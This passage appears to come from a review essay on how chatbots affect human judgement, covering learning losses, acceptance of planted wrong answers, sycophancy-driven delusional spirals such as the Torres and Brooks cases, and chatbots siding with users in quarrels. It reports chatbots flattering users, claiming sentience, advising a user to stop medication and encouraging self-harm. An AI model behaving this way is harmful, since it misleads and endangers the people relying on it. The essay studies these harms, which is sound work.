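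The comparison assumes that students who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same path as those who didn't. But a teenager who was losing interest in school might well install a chatbot at just that point, and the drop in marks would then look like an effect of the chatbot. The exam loss is 1.4 standard deviations, which is enormous for an effect on learning. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread, and that the loss within single subjects is about half as large. That is still roughly 0.7, compared with about 0.2 in the Turkish school experiment. Some of the difference may come from years of use instead of one session, but some may well come from which students took up AI and when.

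About 81% of the AI users in the Chinese study finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI. The learning losses were concentrated in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. They had not been better students beforehand, and their higher homework marks suggest that they were using AI too.

Studies of single courses, unlike the ALEKS data, can link a student's AI use to that student's exam results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) logged how 153 students in a university course on mathematical proofs used a chatbot. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam. Heavier use of a second tool, which gave feedback only after students had submitted their own attempt, was not associated with lower scores. *Argus* (2026), which scores homework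 for signs of AI use, reports average exam results of 74% among students with the fewest signs and 43% among those with the most. In both studies, the link between AI use and lower scores may exist because struggling students turned to AI more. Chen and colleagues randomised who got access to the tools first, but students chose how many messages to send.

### Why surveys saw so little

According to Rismanchian and colleagues, the share of high school students who admitted to cheating in surveys hardly changed after ChatGPT came out. In the ALEKS logs, which cover the same years, high school students spent almost a third less time on the problems that are easiest to paste into ChatGPT.

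Part of the explanation is what the surveys asked. Students readily say they use AI. About 80% of those in the Chinese study did, and Strömberg and colleagues report that 84% of American upper-secondary students use it for schoolwork. McQuiston (2025) reports a University of Southern California survey in which most college students said they used AI to get quick answers. But in a survey of undergraduates that Kapoor describes for the University of California, only about 9% of AI users said they had used it to cheat. Students who paste a practice problem into ChatGPT may not consider it cheating, and they may be right if the exercise isn't graded.

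Some students also deny using AI. In an earlier study, Rismanchian and other researchers examined the written work of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course. More than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use said they hadn't used it.

Even if students had been completely honest, they would not have revealed the harm, because they may not notice that they have learned less, as in the Turkish experiment. Teachers who judge learning by homework can miss it too. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) found only a weak correlation between homework and midterm scores in a third-semester calculus course (0.19 to 0.29, against about 0.50 in business calculus), though other differences between the courses could explain the difference. ALEKS has the same problem because it infers what students know from their answers, so it treats a student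 who gets more problems right in less time as one who is learning quickly.

Rismanchian and colleagues could avoid being misled by this because they had graph problems, which chatbots had barely affected, and tests that students took under supervision. Graph problems may not remain a useful comparison. Newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser, and the researchers expect the line between the two kinds of problem to keep moving. Once students can hand over graph problems as easily as word problems, time on both will fall together. The quarter term in the regression will absorb the fall as if it were a change in the platform, and the gap between the two kinds of problem will close even if students are learning less. Supervised tests would still reveal a loss, but without an unaffected kind of problem for comparison, it would be much harder to tell whether chatbots had caused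 it.

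## Reasoning tests in which the AI gives wrong answers

The ALEKS logs can't show how closely people check an AI's answers. Shaw and Nave tested this by giving people an AI that was sometimes wrong and seeing whether they noticed. They ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 people, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data.

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen might cost €2.20 together, with the notebook costing €2 more than the pen, and the task is to find the price of the pen. Many people immediately think of 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost €2.20 and the pair €2.40. The correct answer is 10 cents.

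In the AI condition, each puzzle came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. On the notebook puzzle, a participant might have read that the pen costs 20 cents because 2.20 minus 2 leaves 0.20.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom had access to the AI chat window. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they used it, they adopted the AI's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

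The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chat solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when the AI was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, so the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. These averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If they solved those at the usual 46%, their accuracy when they asked and got a wrong answer was about 19%.

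Access to the chat also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the answers it gave were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not noticeably less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave count it as cognitive surrender whenever someone adopts the AI's wrong answer, but they did not observe what people did between reading that answer and giving their own. They therefore count someone who worked through the AI's explanation and missed the flaw the same as someone who copied the answer without thinking.

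In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the chat at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong.

### What money and feedback changed

Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online for their third experiment. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong AI answers they asked for, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted right AI answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

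| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in every column. But wrong AI answers still lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the unpaid group's by about 12. This difference could be due to chance, especially since each participant did only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss. People who were trying harder would have solved more puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose.

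This experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback on its own. Participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an AI system that argued for one of two answers. In the early conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation later went along with the reliable system 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is no clear difference, so wrong answers seem to have reduced trust only when participants were told the answers were wrong.

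Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first of these experiments, participants learned four times in a row that the system had been wrong. It then argued against them on a question they were unsure about, and 61% switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who doubts every available answer can also decline to give one. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people did this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured it in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

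The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online so that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model they used, would nearly always make up a wrong answer. For example, it gave Monica's car as a 2007 Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, they declined 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. The drop therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

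People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When nothing was at stake, they answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the unpaid participants rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average with AI and 30 without it. The drop in accuracy may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers accepted "a car" as a correct answer about Monica. Someone with only a vague idea could be right, while someone who copied "Fiat 500" was presumably marked wrong. This doesn't affect how often people declined to answer.

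In three of the experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering pays only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, which works out to a loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 17% right and declined only 2%, for a loss of about 38 cents.

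Payment still made people more careful. In that experiment they consulted the AI slightly less often, and their accuracy with it rose from 10% to 17%. In the two later experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payment with every question. Paid participants with AI then declined 7% or 8% of the time, up from 1% or 2%, while those without AI declined about 40% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no evidence that it did. They conclude that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their ability to use it.

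### How confidence rises without new knowledge

Shaw and Nave's explanation starts from how people normally catch their own mistakes. Their first answer seems wrong, and the doubt prompts them to check it. Someone who thinks "20 cents" may feel a slight doubt and add up the prices. If a chatbot has already given that answer with a clearly written reason, the doubt may never arise, and the person accepts the answer and feels as confident as the explanation sounds. On the film questions, people often had no answer of their own. Their uncertainty would normally have led them to say "I don't know", but a ready answer removed it.

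Jones and colleagues provide the clearest example of this borrowed confidence. In their first experiment, participants answered every question alone before discussing some of them. In the final conversation, the AI system argued against whatever answer the participant had given. Average confidence on that question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

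These participants had already formed an answer, so an AI's answer can have this effect even when it doesn't come first. But the researchers had picked questions each person was unsure about, and a hesitant first answer may offer little protection. The explanation also matters, because in another of their experiments a conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line message that only named the AI's choice.

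Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three reasons why people stop declining to answer: they trust the AI, having an answer at hand makes committing to one seem easier, or fluent wording suppresses their doubt. They can't tell these apart from their data. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose systems that show users conflicting arguments instead of a single fluent conclusion. If fluency is the main cause, people using these systems should say "I don't know" more often, but Xu, Shen and colleagues haven't tested this on people.

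### Following an adviser that is usually right

Participants could not have known that the researchers had set the AI up to fail, and in ordinary use AI answers to factual questions are usually right. In early 2026, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on more than 4,000 difficult factual questions. Of the overviews it could assess, about 91% gave the correct answer. Google objected that the questions are unlike real searches and that the answer key contains errors. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have given better answers.

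Whether participants were sensible to rely on the AI depends on what they knew. Someone who expects an AI to be right nine times in ten has good reason to believe its answer about Monica's car, and participants' average confidence of 76 was lower than an adviser with a 90% record would justify. Marcoccia and colleagues argue instead that the reliance can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

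Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time always follows an AI that is right 90% of the time. Over 100 questions, their score rises from 60 to 90. If the ten questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for them than the rest, they lose about six correct answers on those ten and gain about 36 on the other 90.

Occasionally rejecting the AI's answers would improve a person's score only if they could tell which answers were wrong. When people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment asked the AI for an answer, they rejected 7% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the AI were right 90% of the time, a person with those rejection rates would reject six or seven right answers and only two wrong ones per hundred questions. They would score about 85 at best, compared with 90 if they always followed the AI.

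Following the AI can do more harm than good when some errors are much more serious than others. This happens if each of the six lost answers matters more than six times as much as each of the 36 gained. For example, faster answers about visiting hours do little to make up for a dangerous dose that a nurse would have caught without the AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time on average can also be nearly always wrong on particular subjects, as Step 3.5 Flash was on film details. Following it on such a subject could reduce a person's accuracy from 60% to almost zero.

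Following an AI's answers becomes a cognitive harm if a person starts treating them all as certain, stops making easy checks, or loses the skill that lets them get 60% right on their own. Someone who relies on the AI but remembers that it is wrong one time in ten and checks the most important answers has not been harmed.

### Planted errors and the lack of feedback in everyday use

A person who checks an AI's answer and a person who copies it give the same answer when the AI is right, so researchers can tell them apart only when the AI is wrong. Researchers create such cases by planting errors, and if they place the errors at random, they can attribute any drop in accuracy to the bad advice.

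The drawback is that the AI in these experiments is far less reliable than the ones people normally use. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so people who received feedback had plenty of warning. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, about 48% of people who consulted it on all seven puzzles would have seen only correct answers, and they would have learned from feedback only that the AI was reliable.

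People rarely get even that much feedback in everyday use. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, so mistakes are hard for them to spot. The results of financial or career advice come late and depend on many other things, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Marta would learn the true rent when she looked for a flat, but if the chatbot had overstated it and she had turned the job down, she might never have found out.

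Users can't always check an answer by following its links. The Decoder reports that 56% of the correct AI Overviews in the early 2026 test could not be verified from their linked sources, up from 37% in late 2025. A user who finds no support in the links can't tell whether the answer is wrong or just badly sourced.

### When many people follow the same wrong answer

An AI can make each person more accurate but make the group less accurate. Suppose 100 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 97% of the time. If they all instead follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, the majority will also be right 90% of the time, and when the AI is wrong, everyone will be wrong and nobody will disagree.

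People's mistakes are rarely independent. Without AI, Shaw and Nave's participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many probably fell for the same tempting answer. A vote among them would often have been wrong, and a good AI would have helped. Relying on the AI makes the group less accurate only where its members would otherwise have made different mistakes.

Shared errors are also harder to notice, because a friend who asked the same system will confirm the wrong answer. Asking a different system can reveal the error. Marcoccia and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the question about Monica's vehicle, and all three got it wrong in different ways. ChatGPT said she rode a scooter, Gemini said she had no car of her own, and Claude named the wrong model of Toyota. Anyone who compared two of these answers would have known that at least one was false.

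The Decoder calculates that a 9% error rate would mean millions of wrong answers an hour at Google's scale. Google says the study has "serious holes", and the calculation assumes that Google does no better on everyday searches than on these difficult questions. Even if the total is right, it includes wrong answers that only one person sees. An error is shared only when many people ask the same question and receive the same wrong answer, and Oumi's test doesn't measure how often that happens.

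## Long conversations that end in delusion

In a long conversation, a chatbot can support a false belief for days or weeks while the user becomes increasingly certain of it. Some users have developed what look like delusions, which psychiatrists define as fixed beliefs that do not change despite evidence against them. The press calls this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of psychiatric patients' use of chatbots, notes that the term describes a pattern in reports and is not an established diagnosis.

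### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it in May 2025 about the idea that the world is a simulation. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), he had just been through a difficult break-up and had no history of mental illness that might explain what followed. ChatGPT told him that many people sense something staged about reality, and later that he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. Within a week he believed he was trapped in a false universe and was talking to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. On its advice, he stopped taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine, and cut ties with friends and family.

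He began to doubt ChatGPT when he needed $20 to renew his subscription and its suggestions for raising the money failed. When he demanded the truth, it replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and he believed that too. He was still using ChatGPT when the article appeared, and was now convinced that it was sentient and that he had to protect its morality.

In the same month, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. When he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed two-dimensional, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It then told him that his vague idea about numbers that change over time was revolutionary, and later that it had broken the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent 300 hours over 21 days on the theory and tried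 to warn security agencies. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on his full transcript.

Brooks stopped believing in the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being true close to zero. But Gemini wasn't necessarily more sceptical than ChatGPT. When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of his conversation, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, and Brooks had given Gemini the whole story in a single message, without weeks of enthusiasm before it. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after the episode and is now in therapy, according to the radio station WAER (2026). *Man vs. Machine* (Milton,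 2026) reports that he is also suing OpenAI.

Both men suspected that something was wrong, but they took their doubts to the chatbot itself. Outsiders did not always help. Brooks's best friend saw the screenshots, thought Brooks might be onto something and got caught up in the idea too. But Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who read the transcript later, identified the reply where ChatGPT's tone changed from accurate to flattering. Another man, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks.

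A delusion is a cognitive harm, but it can also change a person's commitments. The New York Times describes Allyson, a mother of two who believed ChatGPT was putting her in touch with beings from another plane. She came to regard one of them as her true partner instead of her husband, and the couple are divorcing.

### A careful reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Someone reading these stories might conclude that only careless thinkers are at risk. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea with a mathematical model. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. In the paper's example she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, and in fact they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

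1. The user states a view. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and otherwise says they are safe.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as the result of a study and a report of one child's reaction. Each fact is either alarming or reassuring. Because vaccines are safe, each is alarming with probability 2/5 and reassuring with probability 3/5. If they were dangerous, the probabilities would be reversed.
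3. The bot chooses what to tell her. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the view she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, the user assumes that every reply is impartial. Suppose she starts at 50%, says that vaccines are dangerous and hears an alarming fact. Bayes' rule gives:

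P(dangerous) = (0.5 × 3/5) / (0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 0.6

Each alarming fact multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. With 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, the odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of danger.

When she is 60% sure of the danger, she is more likely to say "dangerous" than "safe". If she says "dangerous", a bot that always flatters will give her another alarming fact, which raises her belief to 69%. As her belief grows, she says "dangerous" more often and gets more support for it, even though the bot isn't trying to convince her of anything.

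Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from none of the bot's replies to all of them. With an impartial bot, the user almost never became at least 99% sure of the false view. This was clearly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was. The replies then contain no information about vaccines, so the user is as likely to become certain of the false view as of the true one. A bot that invented facts at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also misled the user, but less often, so agreement does harm beyond that of the false facts themselves.

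### Why true facts and warnings only partly help

As a remedy, the researchers stopped the bot from inventing facts, but it could still choose which of its two facts to mention. An impartial bot, which picks at random, would report an alarming fact 40% of the time. A flattering bot can give a worried user a true but alarming fact whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − 3/5 × 3/5). She assumes the bot picked the fact at random, so she gives it full weight.

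This bot is still safer than one that can make things up, because it has to report a reassuring fact whenever it has drawn two of them. An undecided user would hear alarming facts in 40% of rounds, the same as from an impartial bot, and would tend to move towards the truth. But if the bot always flatters, she will hear alarming facts more often than reassuring ones once she is more than about 71% convinced of the danger. If she happens to hear three alarming facts at the start, she reaches 77%.

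The other remedy is to warn users. In this version, the user knows how a flattering bot works and estimates how much this one flatters while learning about vaccines. False certainty becomes much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, it is still more common than with an impartial bot. A reply that agrees with her could be flattery or what the bot found, and she can't ignore such replies without also losing the honest ones. When more than half of replies are sycophantic, she notices and stops trusting the bot.

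Combining both remedies doesn't remove the effect either. Chandra and colleagues suggest that users find flattery harder to spot in selected facts than in invented claims.

But warnings do more than the paper's title suggests. The user in the simplest version is "ideal" only in how she calculates; she is wrong about the bot. Once her expectations about the bot are right on average, she can be 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real people may also respond less well to a warning than the simulated user. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them but carried on.

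The model leaves out friends, newspapers and other chatbots, and assumes the user never stops using the app. This overstates the danger for most people, who hear from other sources every day. It is closer to the situation of someone like Torres, who had cut himself off on the chatbot's advice. The model also leaves out sleeplessness, drugs and mental illness. It shows that flattery could produce false certainty in a healthy person, but not how often this happens.

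### What users' chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers agreed with about 78% of the labels in a sample they checked. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, or more than 80% according to the paper's introduction. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, as ChatGPT had with Brooks, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21%.

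The overall figure for sycophancy is less striking than it looks, because it counts summaries of what the user has just said, which good listeners also give. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people who came to no harm received less flattery. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model known for being agreeable, and newer models may behave differently.

Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to send or elicit them. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

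Often no single reply looks alarming. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that this harm comes from many small affirmations, each warm and reasonable in context, so a filter that checks replies one at a time will miss it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* similarly describes users drifting towards delusion over days or weeks, rarely with a clear turning point.

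### Whether chatbots cause delusions or worsen them

The technology blogger Gruber (2025) objected that the report on Torres contained plenty of evidence that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but none that it had caused them. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built new technology into their delusions for over a century. Someone becoming ill today might well fix on a chatbot, as earlier patients fixed on radio waves or satellites. Early mania also makes people sleep less and talk more, so the illness could explain the 16-hour conversations as well as the strange beliefs.

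Even with a complete transcript, experts disagreed about whether Brooks had been psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use might have contributed. Brooks said he had smoked cannabis for decades without such problems. His own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

Doctors' case reports mostly describe a chatbot making an existing problem worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old already diagnosed with psychosis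 who had improved little after six weeks of medication and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot use could have slowed his recovery, or he could have withdrawn to the chatbot because he was not recovering.

Studies of medical records cover far more patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness and found cases in which chatbots seemed to have worsened the patient's condition, mainly by strengthening delusions. Moore and colleagues put the number of these patients at 38.

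The largest study so far covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians there began it after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose contact with a chatbot had worsened their grip on reality. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) reports that the chatbot had reinforced already distorted ideas in 18 of these cases, become the object of the delusion in six, set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in three, and helped build the false story in one.

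For 17 of the 28 (61%), this was their first episode of psychosis, compared with 17.6% of patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. The difference could mean that chatbots push some people into psychosis for the first time. But the 28 were also younger than the other patients, and psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when people also use chatbots a lot. People who have been ill before may be better at recognising a delusion, and they may already be in treatment. These explanations can't be separated using the records. The records also include chatbot use only when a patient mentioned it or a clinician asked, so 28 is probably too low.

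Most of this evidence suggests that chatbots worsen delusions in people who were already vulnerable. A few people with no known illness also seem to be affected, but in each case it is unclear whether the chatbot or something unnoticed was the cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's sycophancy act together, which would mean that neither is the sole cause. The cause matters for deciding whom to protect, but a chatbot that worsens an existing illness still does harm. Torres stopped taking prescribed medicine because ChatGPT told him to, which would have been dangerous whatever had started his delusion.

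### How many people are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is roughly 490,000 people. The company had written descriptions of these signs and measured how often conversations matched them, and about 0.01% of messages did.

OpenAI warned that because these signs are so rare, small measurement errors can greatly change the result. If its method wrongly flagged only five ordinary users in 10,000, those errors would account for most of the seven in 10,000 that OpenAI found. Automatic labels can be unreliable even where the signs are more common. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the language model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers confirmed only 82. OpenAI's method could also miss people, since someone can describe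 a delusion calmly and in ordinary words.

OpenAI estimated that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, which Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, described as an admission that they show signs of "AI psychosis". The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, which would be more than two million of 700 million users if they resemble the general population. Some of these people would show signs of psychosis in their conversations even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. OpenAI's estimate therefore roughly indicates how many vulnerable people talk to ChatGPT each week. To find out how many ChatGPT makes worse, researchers would have to follow such people over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

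### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

Conversations with an AI can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three exchanges, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

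The same researchers later found that the effect disappeared when they told the AI model to persuade people without using facts. This fits the Bayesian model, in which the user responds sensibly to what she hears but goes wrong because of how the bot selects it.

The technique also works in the other direction. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with 2,724 people for or against conspiracy theories they were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, even with OpenAI's normal safeguards. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and a second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the new beliefs.

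None of this shows that a chatbot could talk someone out of a clinical delusion. The participants were survey volunteers, and a delusion is by definition resistant to evidence. The researchers had also instructed the model to disagree from the first message, whereas Brooks's ChatGPT had been agreeing with him for three weeks. Gemini's reply to him was closer to the experiment, since it assessed his theory without having helped to develop it. By then, though, he already doubted the theory because the experts he had written to had not replied for weeks.

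## Asking a flattering chatbot about a quarrel

Delusions like those of Torres and Brooks are rare, but many people ask chatbots about quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. They measured how often chatbots take the user's side, and then tested whether being sided with makes people less willing to reconcile.

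### How often chatbots take the user's side

Most earlier research counted a reply as sycophantic if it agreed with a false claim. Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it both disagrees with the user and flatters them.

The researchers gave 11 AI models three sets of texts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about questionable actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They excluded neutral and ambiguous replies and calculated the share of the rest that endorsed the user's action.

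In response to requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models endorsed 47% of the doubtful actions. The forum had judged all the Reddit posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with 51% of them. One poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but The Decoder reports that GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

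The 51% is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the models had to give one of two verdicts on these posts, so a model guessing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. The set contained no posts where the forum had backed the poster, so it is hard to tell flattery from poor judgement. The advice requests are better evidence because they come with human answers.

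Those answers came from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists, and friends might have replied differently. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) reports that Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University discussed the study in a letter to *Science*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The researchers chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often expect a neutral outside opinion from AI.

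### Invented quarrels and real ones

In two of the three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's response had supported the poster. Participants read either a reply saying that the poster was right or one saying that the poster was wrong, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Finally, they rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, take steps to improve matters and change something about themselves.

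In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone or interfered in someone's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do.

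The table shows how much people who got flattering replies differed from people who got critical ones. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Invented quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Invented quarrel, stated source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
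| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When people asked about their own quarrels, flattering replies made them feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals imply effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.25, so flattery changed people's judgement considerably more than their intentions. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

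A warm, chatty tone made no difference to either judgement, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. They trusted a supposed human more than an AI, but flattery influenced them about equally in both cases.

Participants called the flattering model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. Stanford University (2026) suggests that people miss the flattery partly because chatbots phrase it in neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and asked the model about it. The model attributed his behavior to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

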